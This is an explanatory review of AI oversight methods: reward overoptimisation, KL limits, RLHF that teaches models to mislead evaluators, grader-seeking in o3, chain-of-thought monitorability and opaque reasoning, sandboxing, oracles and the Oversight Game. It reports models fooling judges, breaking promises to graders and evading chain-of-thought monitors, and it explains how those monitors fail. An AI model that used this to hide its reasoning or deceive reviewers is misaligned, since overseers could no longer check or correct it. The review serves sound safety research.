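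Suppose the chance of the judge overrating a patch by more than t points is 1/t², so that one patch in a million is overrated by more than 1,000 points. If the agent learns to submit such patches 1% of the time and otherwise behaves normally, its average score rises by at least about 10 points, even if its patches are no better. The KL divergence from its normal behaviour is only about 0.08 nats, less than half that of picking the better of two drafts. If the agent instead looks for errors of more than a million points, it needs only one in every 100,000 patches for the same minimum gain, and the KL divergence falls to about 0.00015 nats. Still larger errors would reduce it further, so no KL limit above zero can rule out this kind of exploitation.

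By contrast, Kwa and colleagues proved that when the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit, provided quality is also light-tailed and has no upper bound.

They also looked for heavy tails in two real reward models. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and even a deliberate search for text with extreme scores found little to exploit. If a model used the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, while it would diverge from the original model by more than 13 nats. But real judges' errors probably depend on quality, and future judges might have heavier tails.

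A company can limit this failure by using scores with a maximum. If a reviewer can only approve or reject a patch, for example, a bad patch can score no higher than a good one. An agent can still learn which bad patches get approved, but a rare mistaken approval can no longer outweigh all the other scores.

The quantilizer's bound on harm holds even with heavy tails, because it doesn't depend on the size of the scores, but heavy tails can make the method useless. Kwa and his colleagues also studied choosing at random from everything that scores above a threshold. When the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually returns average quality to its starting level, because almost everything above the threshold scored that high because of error.

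### When the trusted policy is an imitation

Taylor's bound and the KL limit both depend on keeping the model close to something trustworthy. In practice, developers usually keep it close to a model that imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this substitution weakens a KL limit where it is most needed. Two of them, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, had worked on the earlier design for an agent in a sealed room.

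The argument begins with an ideal imitator, which weighs every possible explanation of people's past behaviour and gives simpler ones more probability. One such explanation is that people behave normally until some unprecedented event, and then do whatever earns the highest reward. Until the event happens, this explanation fits the evidence as well as the true one, so the imitator must give it some probability. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then switch to maximising reward. The switch adds to the agent's KL divergence from the imitator only once, by an amount that depends mainly on how long a program it takes to describe the event and the goal, both of which may be simple.

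More training data barely helps. It rules out events that have already happened, but as the data grows, the simplest event that has yet to happen becomes more complex only extremely slowly. The researchers compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They then tried a small version of the problem with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student, and an agent built on another copy learned to play the teacher. The agent received more reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. They capped the agent's KL divergence from the original model at 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

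With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned the agent half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its budget early in the conversation, and staying silent after that used almost none of the rest. With 10 nats, it fell silent less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared the conversations, it preferred the original model to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

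A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the original model shows in roughly one of every 22,000 conversations. Cohen and his colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering an anxious student with silence. The agent stayed close to the original model but probably moved further from the people that model imitates.

Longer conversations with the same total budget did not make the teacher behave more normally. At 20 nats, it was silent for a larger share of the longer conversations because more of each conversation came after the switch. The researchers therefore recommend that developers limit total KL divergence instead of the average per token. As with the quantilizer's limit, a small allowance for each step can add up to a large one over a long run.

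They also propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of several plausible models of the trusted person gives it. If one of these models gives zero probability to an engineer disabling a security check, so does the imitator. These lowest probabilities can add up to less than one, and the agent uses the remaining probability to ask for help. If the plausible models include the correct one, limiting the agent's KL divergence from this imitator is at least as strict as limiting its divergence from the real person.

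Nobody knows how to build such an imitator efficiently. It would sometimes have to stop and ask, though in theory less and less often, and it could hold back superhuman performance. The negative result is also limited, because it concerns an ideal imitator that no one could run and the experiment produced only an unhelpful teacher. But the weakness it revealed also affects the quantilizer. The one-in-a-million risk in the coding example was the engineers' own, and a model that imitates them might be riskier in situations they never faced.

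### When people are the judges

In Gao and his colleagues' experiments, one reward model gave misleading scores while another supplied the true score. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on human approval would mislead people too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model on people's ratings, then optimises a language model to score highly on that reward model.

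The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. For the questions, they tried a reward model made for the task and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. After training, evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned bonuses for being right.

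| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong work approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose, but correctness barely changed. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it solved doesn't explain the rise. Programming evaluators even spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

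The question-answering model learned to argue more consistently and to support wrong answers with better-chosen or invented evidence. The programming model made fewer of the mistakes that people look for first. Its incorrect programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which those programs often passed. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model misled people far less often, so the weak reward probably caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

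A detector that was nearly perfect at spotting deliberately planted flaws did little better than chance on these models. So a company that tests its reviewer only on planted flaws could miss the kind of error that its own training produces. The study used small models and gave evaluators little time, and a reviewer with a whole day might have done much better.

Training against an automated monitor carries the same risk. To avoid it, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) use gradient routing to confine what a model learns from detected cheating to a removable part of the network (*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*). Removing that part also prevented some cheating that the monitor had missed, though only in small models with simple monitors.

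### Models that aim to please the grader

A model might learn a few tricks that happen to fool its judge, or it might learn to work out what the judge will reward. The second is more worrying because it can carry over to new tasks and judges. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure it.

The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, and users who preferred ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then measured how often each copy used list comprehensions and subtracted the second copy's rate from the first's. The difference would be 100 percentage points if both copies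 always followed the grader, and −100 if they always followed the users. Reversing the preferences helps distinguish following the grader from a general tendency to use whatever the documents mention.

They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, whether the grader disagreed with users or developers. When the disagreement in the documents was between two other authorities, the gap stayed close to zero. As a check, they also tested an open model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. Its gap on list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

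The effect also appeared in a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then could finish its task only by using it. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded had much more influence on whether it kept its promise in the late version of o3 than in the early version. An agent like this might pass every safety test because it guesses that the test rewards honesty. Penalising it for breaking promises might only change its beliefs about what graders reward. These results come from an older model without safety training, so they don't show how large the effect is in products that people use.

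Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The aim is to find the pressures that spread misaligned traits, so that developers can deal with the cause. Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure, because a habit of working out what any reviewer wants is rewarded on almost every task, while a trick for fooling one reviewer works only with that reviewer. In the toy model from *Physics of RL*, enough variety could make reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at the start.

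A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its simplest form,

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with reward / average reward.

Suppose half the agent's patches come with a confident description, and the reviewer approves 60% of those and 40% of the rest, for whatever reason. If training copies patches in proportion to their approval rate, the share of confident patches rises by the covariance between confidence and approval (0.05) divided by the average approval rate (0.5). This is an increase of 0.1, which brings the share to 60%. After five such rounds it reaches 88%, although nobody chose to reward confidence.

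In experiments, a small simulated policy behaved as the equation predicts. Traits that correlated positively with reward became more common, and those that correlated negatively became rarer. If no attempt showed a trait, its frequency couldn't change. Training therefore can't strengthen a way of fooling the reviewer that the agent never tries, which gives a company a reason to combine limits on optimisation with filtering.

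### Training the model to be checkable

A developer can reward an agent only for work that a weaker judge can check, instead of limiting how long the agent is trained. This caps the agent's performance at what it can justify to that judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They call work legible if a reader accepts it when it is right and isn't fooled by similar work that is wrong.

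First they trained a model only to get the right answer. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

Then they trained a large model, the prover, together with a smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then practised two roles, a helpful one that earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and a sneaky one that earned reward for convincing but incorrect solutions. In the next round, the verifier trained on both kinds of solution, including the incorrect ones that had fooled it.

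By the end, the helpful solutions were correct much more often than the original model's, and people could judge both about equally well. The helpful solutions were still less accurate than those of the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and his colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

Training worked when the verifier had used between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 as much computation as the prover, and larger verifiers within that range were harder to exploit. At 1/10,000, training became unstable and produced a weak prover whose work was hard to check. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover was accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier didn't become harder to fool. The team suspects that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though poor training settings may also have contributed.

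The method needs problems with known answers to distinguish helpful solutions from sneaky ones during training. A company has known answers for some programming tasks, but not for whether a patch hides a security hole. The team tested the method on only one fairly easy kind of problem. Hu and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that a model trained against a judge can learn to cheat too subtly for the judge to notice. People found the sneaky solutions harder to catch in later rounds, but the study that showed this had design flaws.

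The legibility tax may be smaller than it looked. The prover had to solve each problem with readable reasoning, which may have made it worse at solving them. Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting one model reason without this constraint and training a second to turn the result into a clear proof. That would also avoid training pressure on the first model's chain of thought, which they fear could encourage a model to hide its intentions.

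## Can limiting unwritten reasoning keep a model's thinking readable?

The coding agent usually writes a chain of thought before it submits a patch, and the reviewer can read both. The reviewer may learn more from a line such as "the tests don't cover this case, so I'll leave it broken" than from an hour of studying the patch. But the agent also does some reasoning inside the network without writing it down. The more it can work out that way, the less the reviewer learns from what it writes.

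Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict what matters about a model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating, from what the monitor can observe. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests of it. In some, the task contains a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the hint changed the model's answer. In others, the problem has few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify which one the model followed. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Models that wrote longer chains of thought were also easier to monitor.

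### Why hard problems come out in writing

Most language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. To choose the next token, the model passes information up through the stack once. Each layer can use what lower layers computed at earlier points in the text, but not what higher layers did. In a model with 100 layers, a calculation can therefore pass through at most 100 layers in sequence before the model writes something, however long the prompt is.

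Some large jobs need few steps in sequence. A model can look for the same typo in 500 files mostly in parallel. But if it has to follow a value through 500 functions, each of which changes the result of the one before, it must work through them in order unless it finds a shortcut. When the layers run out, the model has to write down an intermediate result. That text enters at the bottom of the stack, and the model gets another 100 layers. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning, a calculation can run through up to 100,000 layers, but only the written tokens carry results from the top of the stack back to the bottom.

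Serial depth is the number of steps in a computation that have to happen one after another. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest run of such steps without anything a person can read in between, and provide an algorithm that calculates an upper bound on it for a given network. They want systems with high serial depth but low opaque serial depth, which can think for a long time but have to keep putting their thoughts into words.

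Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, base a safety argument on limits to unwritten reasoning. A model would probably need sophisticated planning to carry out a serious cyberattack or copy itself out of a company's systems unnoticed, and it has to do long planning in writing. On easier tasks, a model may write out its thinking only from habit. Monitors can still catch misbehaviour on these tasks, but the model could stop writing its thinking down.

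About forty researchers, some of them at OpenAI and Google, signed that paper, and they called this readability new and fragile (TNW, 2026). Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, lists four threats to it: drift in the written reasoning away from legible English, direct pressure from training, indirect pressure from training, and designs that reason in internal states instead of words.

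### Designs that need fewer words

A looped transformer sends information through the same layers several times before it writes a token, whereas an ordinary transformer uses each layer once. Ifeng (2026), a Chinese news site, cites a Google paper in which a model with k layers, looped L times, performed nearly as well as an ordinary model with k × L layers on many reasoning tasks. In another study, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters matched the results of a model with about 50 billion.

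Other designs go further and pass internal states from one token to the next. A written token from a vocabulary of 200,000 entries carries at most about 17.6 bits of information, while an internal state of 5,000 16-bit numbers has room for 80,000 bits. A model that can pass such states forward has much less need to write out its intermediate results.

The table compares three invented models, each with 100 layers and each producing 1,000 tokens or internal steps.

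| Design | What carries results back to the bottom layer | Most layers in sequence with nothing readable between them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Written tokens | 100 |
| Looped three times per token | Internal states within each token, then written tokens | 300 |
| Latent reasoning | Internal states throughout | 100,000 |

Looping a model's layers a fixed number of times multiplies the stretch of reasoning that a supervisor can't read by that number. With latent reasoning, that stretch keeps growing for as long as the model works.

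A developer could cap opaque serial depth, but first needs a rule for what counts as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose one in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. A point in the computation counts as readable if pretraining taught the model to produce material there that humans can understand, such as text, code or images. Under this rule, the developer must not add outputs that pretraining gave no meaning, such as invented tokens or blends of several words, or alter the model so that its tokens become a code for another kind of data. Training also must not send correction signals back through the tokens, because this could turn them into a private format.

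To count steps, they treat the model as a circuit of at most 10²⁶ simple gates, each of which turns two 32-bit values into one. One layer contains many steps. Adding up 4,096 numbers, for example, takes 12 steps, because each step can at best halve how many numbers are left. Without the limit on gates, a circuit could replace a long calculation with a shallow but enormous lookup table.

Developers can calculate this measure from a model's design before training it. Sheffield and colleagues found that, across open-weight models, it closely tracked the number of layers, with some exceptions, and had grown slowly in recent years. They expect it to keep growing slowly if developers continue scaling ordinary transformers, but to jump sharply with a switch to latent reasoning. A depth cap could therefore rule out the most worrying designs while barely restricting current ones.

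But depth doesn't measure how much a model can do with its layers. After reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used looping, Pachocki announced that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astra is far more capable than GPT-4, so a cap at twice GPT-4's depth would have allowed that progress. The measure also counts text as readable even if later training has made it illegible. A shallow model might also learn skills from a deeper model's outputs that it could not have developed by itself, so Sheffield and colleagues suggest that developers disclose such training.

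### Capping what a model can do without writing

A more direct cap would limit how much a model can accomplish without a chain of thought. Both Sheffield and colleagues and the LessWrong writer draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, ask developers to publish measurements needed to set such a limit, but neither sets one.

To measure this ability, researchers turn off the model's written reasoning and give it tasks that people have completed against the clock. The model's time horizon is usually the task length at which it succeeds half the time. These are minutes of human work, and the model itself may answer in seconds. If h is the horizon and t is how long the task takes a person, one common curve for the success rate is

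1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

If β is 1 and the horizon is 25 minutes, the model completes 80% of tasks that take a person about six minutes, 20% of tasks that take 100 minutes and 10% of tasks that take nearly four hours. A cap at 25 minutes would therefore still let the model complete some longer tasks without writing out its reasoning. If a company is worried about one disastrous patch in a thousand, it should base the cap on the longest harmful task the agent sometimes manages without written reasoning, which may be far longer than the horizon.

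The average can also hide differences between subjects, since a model might be much better at unwritten arithmetic than at planning software changes. The company could use its own repair jobs as tasks and time its engineers on them. It could then lower the cap as it gives the agent access to more sensitive code, because less planning would be enough to cause serious harm there.

### Better pretraining means more unwritten reasoning

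Draganover collected evidence that models with lower pretraining loss can do more without a chain of thought. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a satirical summary written by an AI model, reports an estimate that, without visible reasoning, an OpenAI internal model can complete tasks that take a person 25 minutes (range 15 to 50). If the trend continues, models will manage hour-long tasks this way in 2027. The post describes the growth in this ability as exponential because the plot is a straight line.

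The analysis also covers 25 open-weight models and estimates their loss on internal code, documents and chat messages from one alignment team. Commercial models were harder to test because users can't always switch off their reasoning. The post therefore excluded any Claude model that reasoned on more than 10% of the samples, and marked an answer wrong if the model had reasoned before giving it. Marking those answers wrong would make the remaining Claude models look slightly weaker than they are.

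OpenAI's own research supports the main finding. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, report that lower loss and some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can also improve its ability to control what its chain of thought contains. They call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up. Their conclusion matches the direction of draganover's trend but doesn't make the 25-minute estimate more precise.

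The effects of loss and depth are hard to separate by comparing finished models, because models with lower loss are often larger and have more layers. A cleaner test would train models with the same number of layers to different levels of loss, and measure how much each could do without writing out its reasoning. If the models with lower loss could do more, a cap on depth would not be enough to limit unwritten reasoning.

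*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed figures that OpenAI published for 13 models, measured on text from OpenAI's own codebase. The loss, or log perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, loss falls as much in five months as it used to in three years.

How a model improves affects how much of its reasoning a supervisor can read. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress between them came mostly from post-training and from models that reason in writing, so much of the added ability came with text for a monitor to read. Since GPT-5.3, pretraining has been improving again, which strengthens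 the reasoning a model can do without writing it down. The post also notes a concern that the shape of the loss curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI had little text to test on.

If lowering a model's loss strengthens its unwritten reasoning, a company that caps unwritten reasoning will probably have to stop lowering loss, whether or not the industry adopts loss as a shared limit. Barlark's summary adds that limiting loss doesn't by itself limit unwritten reasoning, because a change of architecture can strengthen that reasoning without changing the loss.

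### What happened with Astra

Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, appears to be an example. According to Barlark, it scored about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend of earlier models on one benchmark of unwritten reasoning, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored about 8 above the trend on another. OpenAI's trend line included Astra, which made Astra look roughly normal, but Draganover refitted the line without it.

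Leaving Astra out when fitting the trend is the better way to test whether it broke the trend, since an unusual point shifts the line towards itself. But the size of the jump is less certain than 6.6 standard deviations might suggest, because a modest number of models gives only a rough estimate of how much models normally vary, and models from one company tend to resemble one another.

Astra was also harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting "a substantial decrease" compared with previous models. In its safety overview, OpenAI warned that models in Astra's class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence for this came from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection, and the risk seemed largely confined to tasks that needed little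 reasoning. This roughly fits Korbak's argument that harder tasks should still force the model to write. OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions.

Looping may not have caused Astra's loss of monitorability. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka saw no evidence that it had. In an essay that Wallstreetcn translated into Chinese, he argued that more capable models write less because they make fewer mistakes and go back over their work less often. Luna, a smaller model in the GPT-5.6 family, needs 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody calls Sol less interpretable for using fewer. OpenAI later found that some architectural changes strengthen unwritten reasoning, which weakens Raschka's argument but doesn't show how much looping contributed in Astra's case.

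Under either explanation, a supervisor would have less reasoning to read. A cap on unwritten ability would apply in both cases, because it limits what the model can do without writing out its reasoning.

The problem extends beyond OpenAI's models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models from several developers before release. Drawing on this work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

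### Keeping the written part informative

A cap on unwritten reasoning can make a model write out its reasoning on long tasks, but it can't ensure that the writing is honest or clear. A developer can make the writing less honest or clear by rewarding or penalising the model for what it writes. For example, if training penalises a coding agent for mentioning a shortcut, the agent may learn to keep taking shortcuts without mentioning them.

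*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways training can make a model's reasoning less informative even when the judge never sees the chain of thought. First, a model that learns to make its answers look safe may start doing the same in its reasoning. Second, because the answer follows from the reasoning, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. A company can therefore have this problem even if it rewards its agent only for approved patches. The paper also introduces a countermeasure for each cause.

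Developers sometimes reward the reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood estimates that a check of 100 random samples would probably have caught it. If 8% of samples are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones include none is about 1 in 4,000. An earlier error affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples, so the same check would have had at most about a 1% chance of finding it.

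OpenAI reported similar accidents with several of its models. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough pressure of this kind would reduce monitorability. Redwood suggests that such training mostly changes a model's tendency to write out its reasoning when it doesn't need to, rather than how much reasoning it can do without writing. If so, a cap on unwritten reasoning would still protect monitoring on the hardest tasks but would do little on easy ones.

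The evidence on ordinary reinforcement learning has become less reassuring. In 2025, OpenAI found that monitorability rose early in two large training runs and did not fall much afterwards. It also found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought, which suggested that they would struggle to hide their reasoning. Later work by Wang and colleagues shows that reinforcement learning can improve that control.

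Some of the damage may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own answer. They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

uncertainty about the answer − uncertainty about the answer after reading the reasoning.

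If four answers seem equally likely before the reasoning, the uncertainty is 2 bits. Reasoning that leaves one answer removes both bits, and reasoning that leaves two equally likely answers removes one bit. The method needs no labels or monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to satisfy a particular monitor.

They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one through compression, another through training against a monitor and the third through training on invented documents. Monitorability improved in all three. But a chain of thought can reveal what the answer will be without revealing why the model chose it. For example, a supervisor who reads "I'll move the check to a settings file" can predict the coding agent's patch but can't tell why the agent is moving the check.

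### Paying for more words

A company can also get a model to do more of its reasoning in writing, and less inside the network, by choosing a smaller model and letting it think for longer. OpenAI tested this with a family of models whose pretraining computation varied a hundredfold. It gave each model the same reinforcement learning tasks, then compared models of equal ability. A smaller model that reasoned at length could perform about as well as a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor.

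This experiment comes closest to testing the cap, because it holds performance roughly constant while moving more of the work into text. The drawbacks, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax, are extra computation when the model runs and a small loss of ability. The longer wait for an answer might matter too, but OpenAI didn't measure it. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of the middle-sized models didn't fit the pattern. The tests covered mathematics, science and coding, so the trade-off might be worse on unfamiliar work.

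The result also shows how an ordinary limit on computation can make a model's thinking harder to read. If the company saves money by restricting how many tokens its agent may write, it rewards the agent for doing more of its thinking inside the network, without writing it down. It would do better to limit the size or depth of the model and allow plenty of written reasoning.

When a model has written little, the monitor can ask follow-up questions, such as whether the model used a hint. OpenAI found that these questions generally made the model easier to monitor, especially when it had reasoned only briefly at first. The model's reasoning about the question helped the monitor more than its answer did. A company could limit the extra computation by asking follow-up questions only about suspicious patches.

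### Reading the network instead

If supervisors could read a model's thoughts from its internal activations, they might not need it to write them down. Barlark notes that Kaplan points to monitors of this kind, and that OpenAI also expects new approaches to monitorability. An activation monitor could cover the short tasks that a model can already do without writing out its reasoning, and it could let a company keep improving its model without waiting for anyone to agree on a cap.

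The simplest activation monitor is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise some property, such as an intention to give an unsafe answer, from the numbers inside the network. Bakker and Anwar trained a model in a way that helped both probes and chain-of-thought monitors predict unsafe responses, which is some evidence that probes work. But the probes improved when the model's written reasoning became more informative. That supports using the two together more than replacing one with the other, and OpenAI also describes them as complementary.

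Researchers have also built natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text. The text could help a supervisor notice something it had not thought to look for, whereas a probe detects only the property it was trained on. But Sheffield and colleagues don't count such text as a readable stop if training has strongly optimised it to carry information about the activations. The words could then be a code that another network can read, without meaning what a person would take them to mean.

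Redwood warns that activation monitors, like written reasoning, become less trustworthy when a model is trained against them. A probe also needs examples for which researchers know the truth, and these often come from models they have deliberately made to misbehave. The probe may then miss faults that arise in ordinary training, as the detector in Wen and colleagues' experiments did.

Before a company relies on a monitor that reads only activations, it could compare that monitor with one that reads the chain of thought. The first would check an agent that can do an hour's work without writing out its reasoning, and the second would check an equally capable agent that writes out more of its reasoning. The faults would come from ordinary training rather than being planted deliberately. If the first monitor caught as many faults as the second, the company would have a good reason to lift the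 cap on unwritten reasoning.

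## Do limits on tools, access and autonomy hold?

A company that can't follow all of its coding agent's reasoning can still limit the agent's tools, permissions and network access.

### Giving the reviewer less to judge

A coding agent that can edit only the log-in code gives its reviewer less to worry about than one that can also change the payment system and deploy its own work. Security engineers use the term "least privilege" for giving a program only the permissions its current task requires. The agent might get write access to a single folder and a password that expires when the task ends.

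Isolation goes further by confining the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment that the company can wipe afterwards. Reversible steps also make a reviewer's mistakes less harmful, because the damage is limited to what happens before somebody notices. If the company can restore yesterday's software in five minutes, the reviewer can approve some patches on fairly weak evidence. Nobody can take back a leaked password, so the agent should have to ask before it does anything that could expose one.

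Limits on copies and communication matter because agents run in large numbers. If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a gap in its sandbox, the chance that at least one of 20,000 independent runs finds a gap is about 86%. If the agents can communicate, the others can use that gap too.

A company can also extend an agent's autonomy in stages, letting it propose patches at first, then merge small ones, and later deploy them. The company needs a long record to justify each new stage. If an agent completes n tasks without a failure, the company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so it needs about 3,000 tasks without a failure to show, at that confidence, that the rate is below one in 1,000. Even that assumes the agent will behave the same way with its new permissions.

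OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* matches safeguards to a model's stage of development. Models in research stay in sandboxes, models in internal use go through alignment tests and close monitoring, and released models have protections against misuse. OpenAI also applies stricter security controls to its more capable models.

### Systems that only answer questions

The strongest limit of this kind is to use an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, but its answers can still affect the world. If an oracle is rewarded for accurate forecasts and people act on them, it may learn to make forecasts that come true because people believed them.

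Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed two designs that reduce an oracle's incentive to manipulate its readers. Their counterfactual oracle earns reward only when a machine hides its answer from everyone and later compares it with what happened, so the oracle gains nothing from influencing its readers. This works for forecasts but not for a software patch, which nobody can evaluate without looking at it. Their low-bandwidth oracle picks its answer from a short list that people wrote in advance. A choice among 1,000 options carries only about 10 bits of information, which leaves little room for manipulation. However, people have to think of the right answer first.

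Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a more ambitious system called Scientist AI. They treat agency as a combination of intelligence, affordances and goals, and try to keep the intelligence while removing most of the affordances and goals. One part generates theories that could explain the data and gives each a probability. Another answers questions by averaging over those theories. The system is designed to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, whereas an ordinary language model is trained to imitate or please people.

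Scientist AI could also check the actions of other systems. It would estimate the probability that each patch causes serious harm, and the company would block any patch whose probability exceeded a threshold. Suppose two theories fit the evidence equally well, and the risk is zero under one and 10% under the other. The average is 5%, so a 1% threshold would block the patch even though nobody has shown that it is harmful.

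The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that only make suggestions would lose out to agents, because waiting for a person to carry out each suggestion is slow and expensive. Agents can also get better at the intellectual part of a task, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and what to think about next. A coding agent that runs its own tests and reads the errors will usually write better patches than a system that has to answer in one go. Developers have since turned their chatbots into agents, much as he predicted.

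The best reply is that a system used as a check doesn't have to compete with agents for work. A company can sell the agent's patches and use the non-agentic system only to judge them. But if acting makes agents more capable, the system judging them may fall behind, which would bring back the capability gap. A non-agentic system is also easy to turn into an agent. A short program can query it for the action that would best achieve some goal, carry out that action and repeat. Scientist AI is therefore more promising as a supervisor than as a limit on what the industry builds, and nobody has yet demonstrated it at the level of frontier models.

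### When an agent should ask

Most companies will use agents anyway, so they have to decide when an agent should stop for approval. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this decision as a game between the agent and a person. At each step, a fixed model proposes an action. The agent chooses whether to go ahead or ask, and at the same time the person chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. If the agent asks and the person is overseeing, the person can change the action or shut the system down. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

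Their main guarantee applies when the game has a shared score, called a potential. Whenever one player changes strategy, that player's payoff must change by exactly as much as the shared score. The rest of each player's payoff depends only on what the other player does. If the agent stops asking at some step, then

change in the person's payoff = change in the agent's payoff + change in the rest of the person's payoff.

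Overman and Bayati add the condition that the last term never falls when the agent stops asking. Then whenever the agent gains from acting alone, the person can't lose. For example, if the agent gains 3 points and the reviewer gains another 1 from fewer interruptions, the reviewer is 4 points better off. But if the reviewer relied on the questions to keep up with the code, and losing them takes away 5 points, the reviewer ends up 2 points worse off and the guarantee fails.

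The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the person the same reward. In one experiment, the penalty was 50 points for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. If oversight always prevents the harm, a question carries a total penalty of 0.2 points and is worth asking when the risk is above 0.2/50, or 0.4%.

Overman and Bayati prove that, if any safe pair of strategies exists, the safe pair with the least oversight is stable, meaning that neither the agent nor the reviewer can reduce oversight alone without giving up safety. But the two may not reach that pair. If the agent never asks and the reviewer never looks, neither gains anything by starting to do so alone, so that pair of strategies is stable too.

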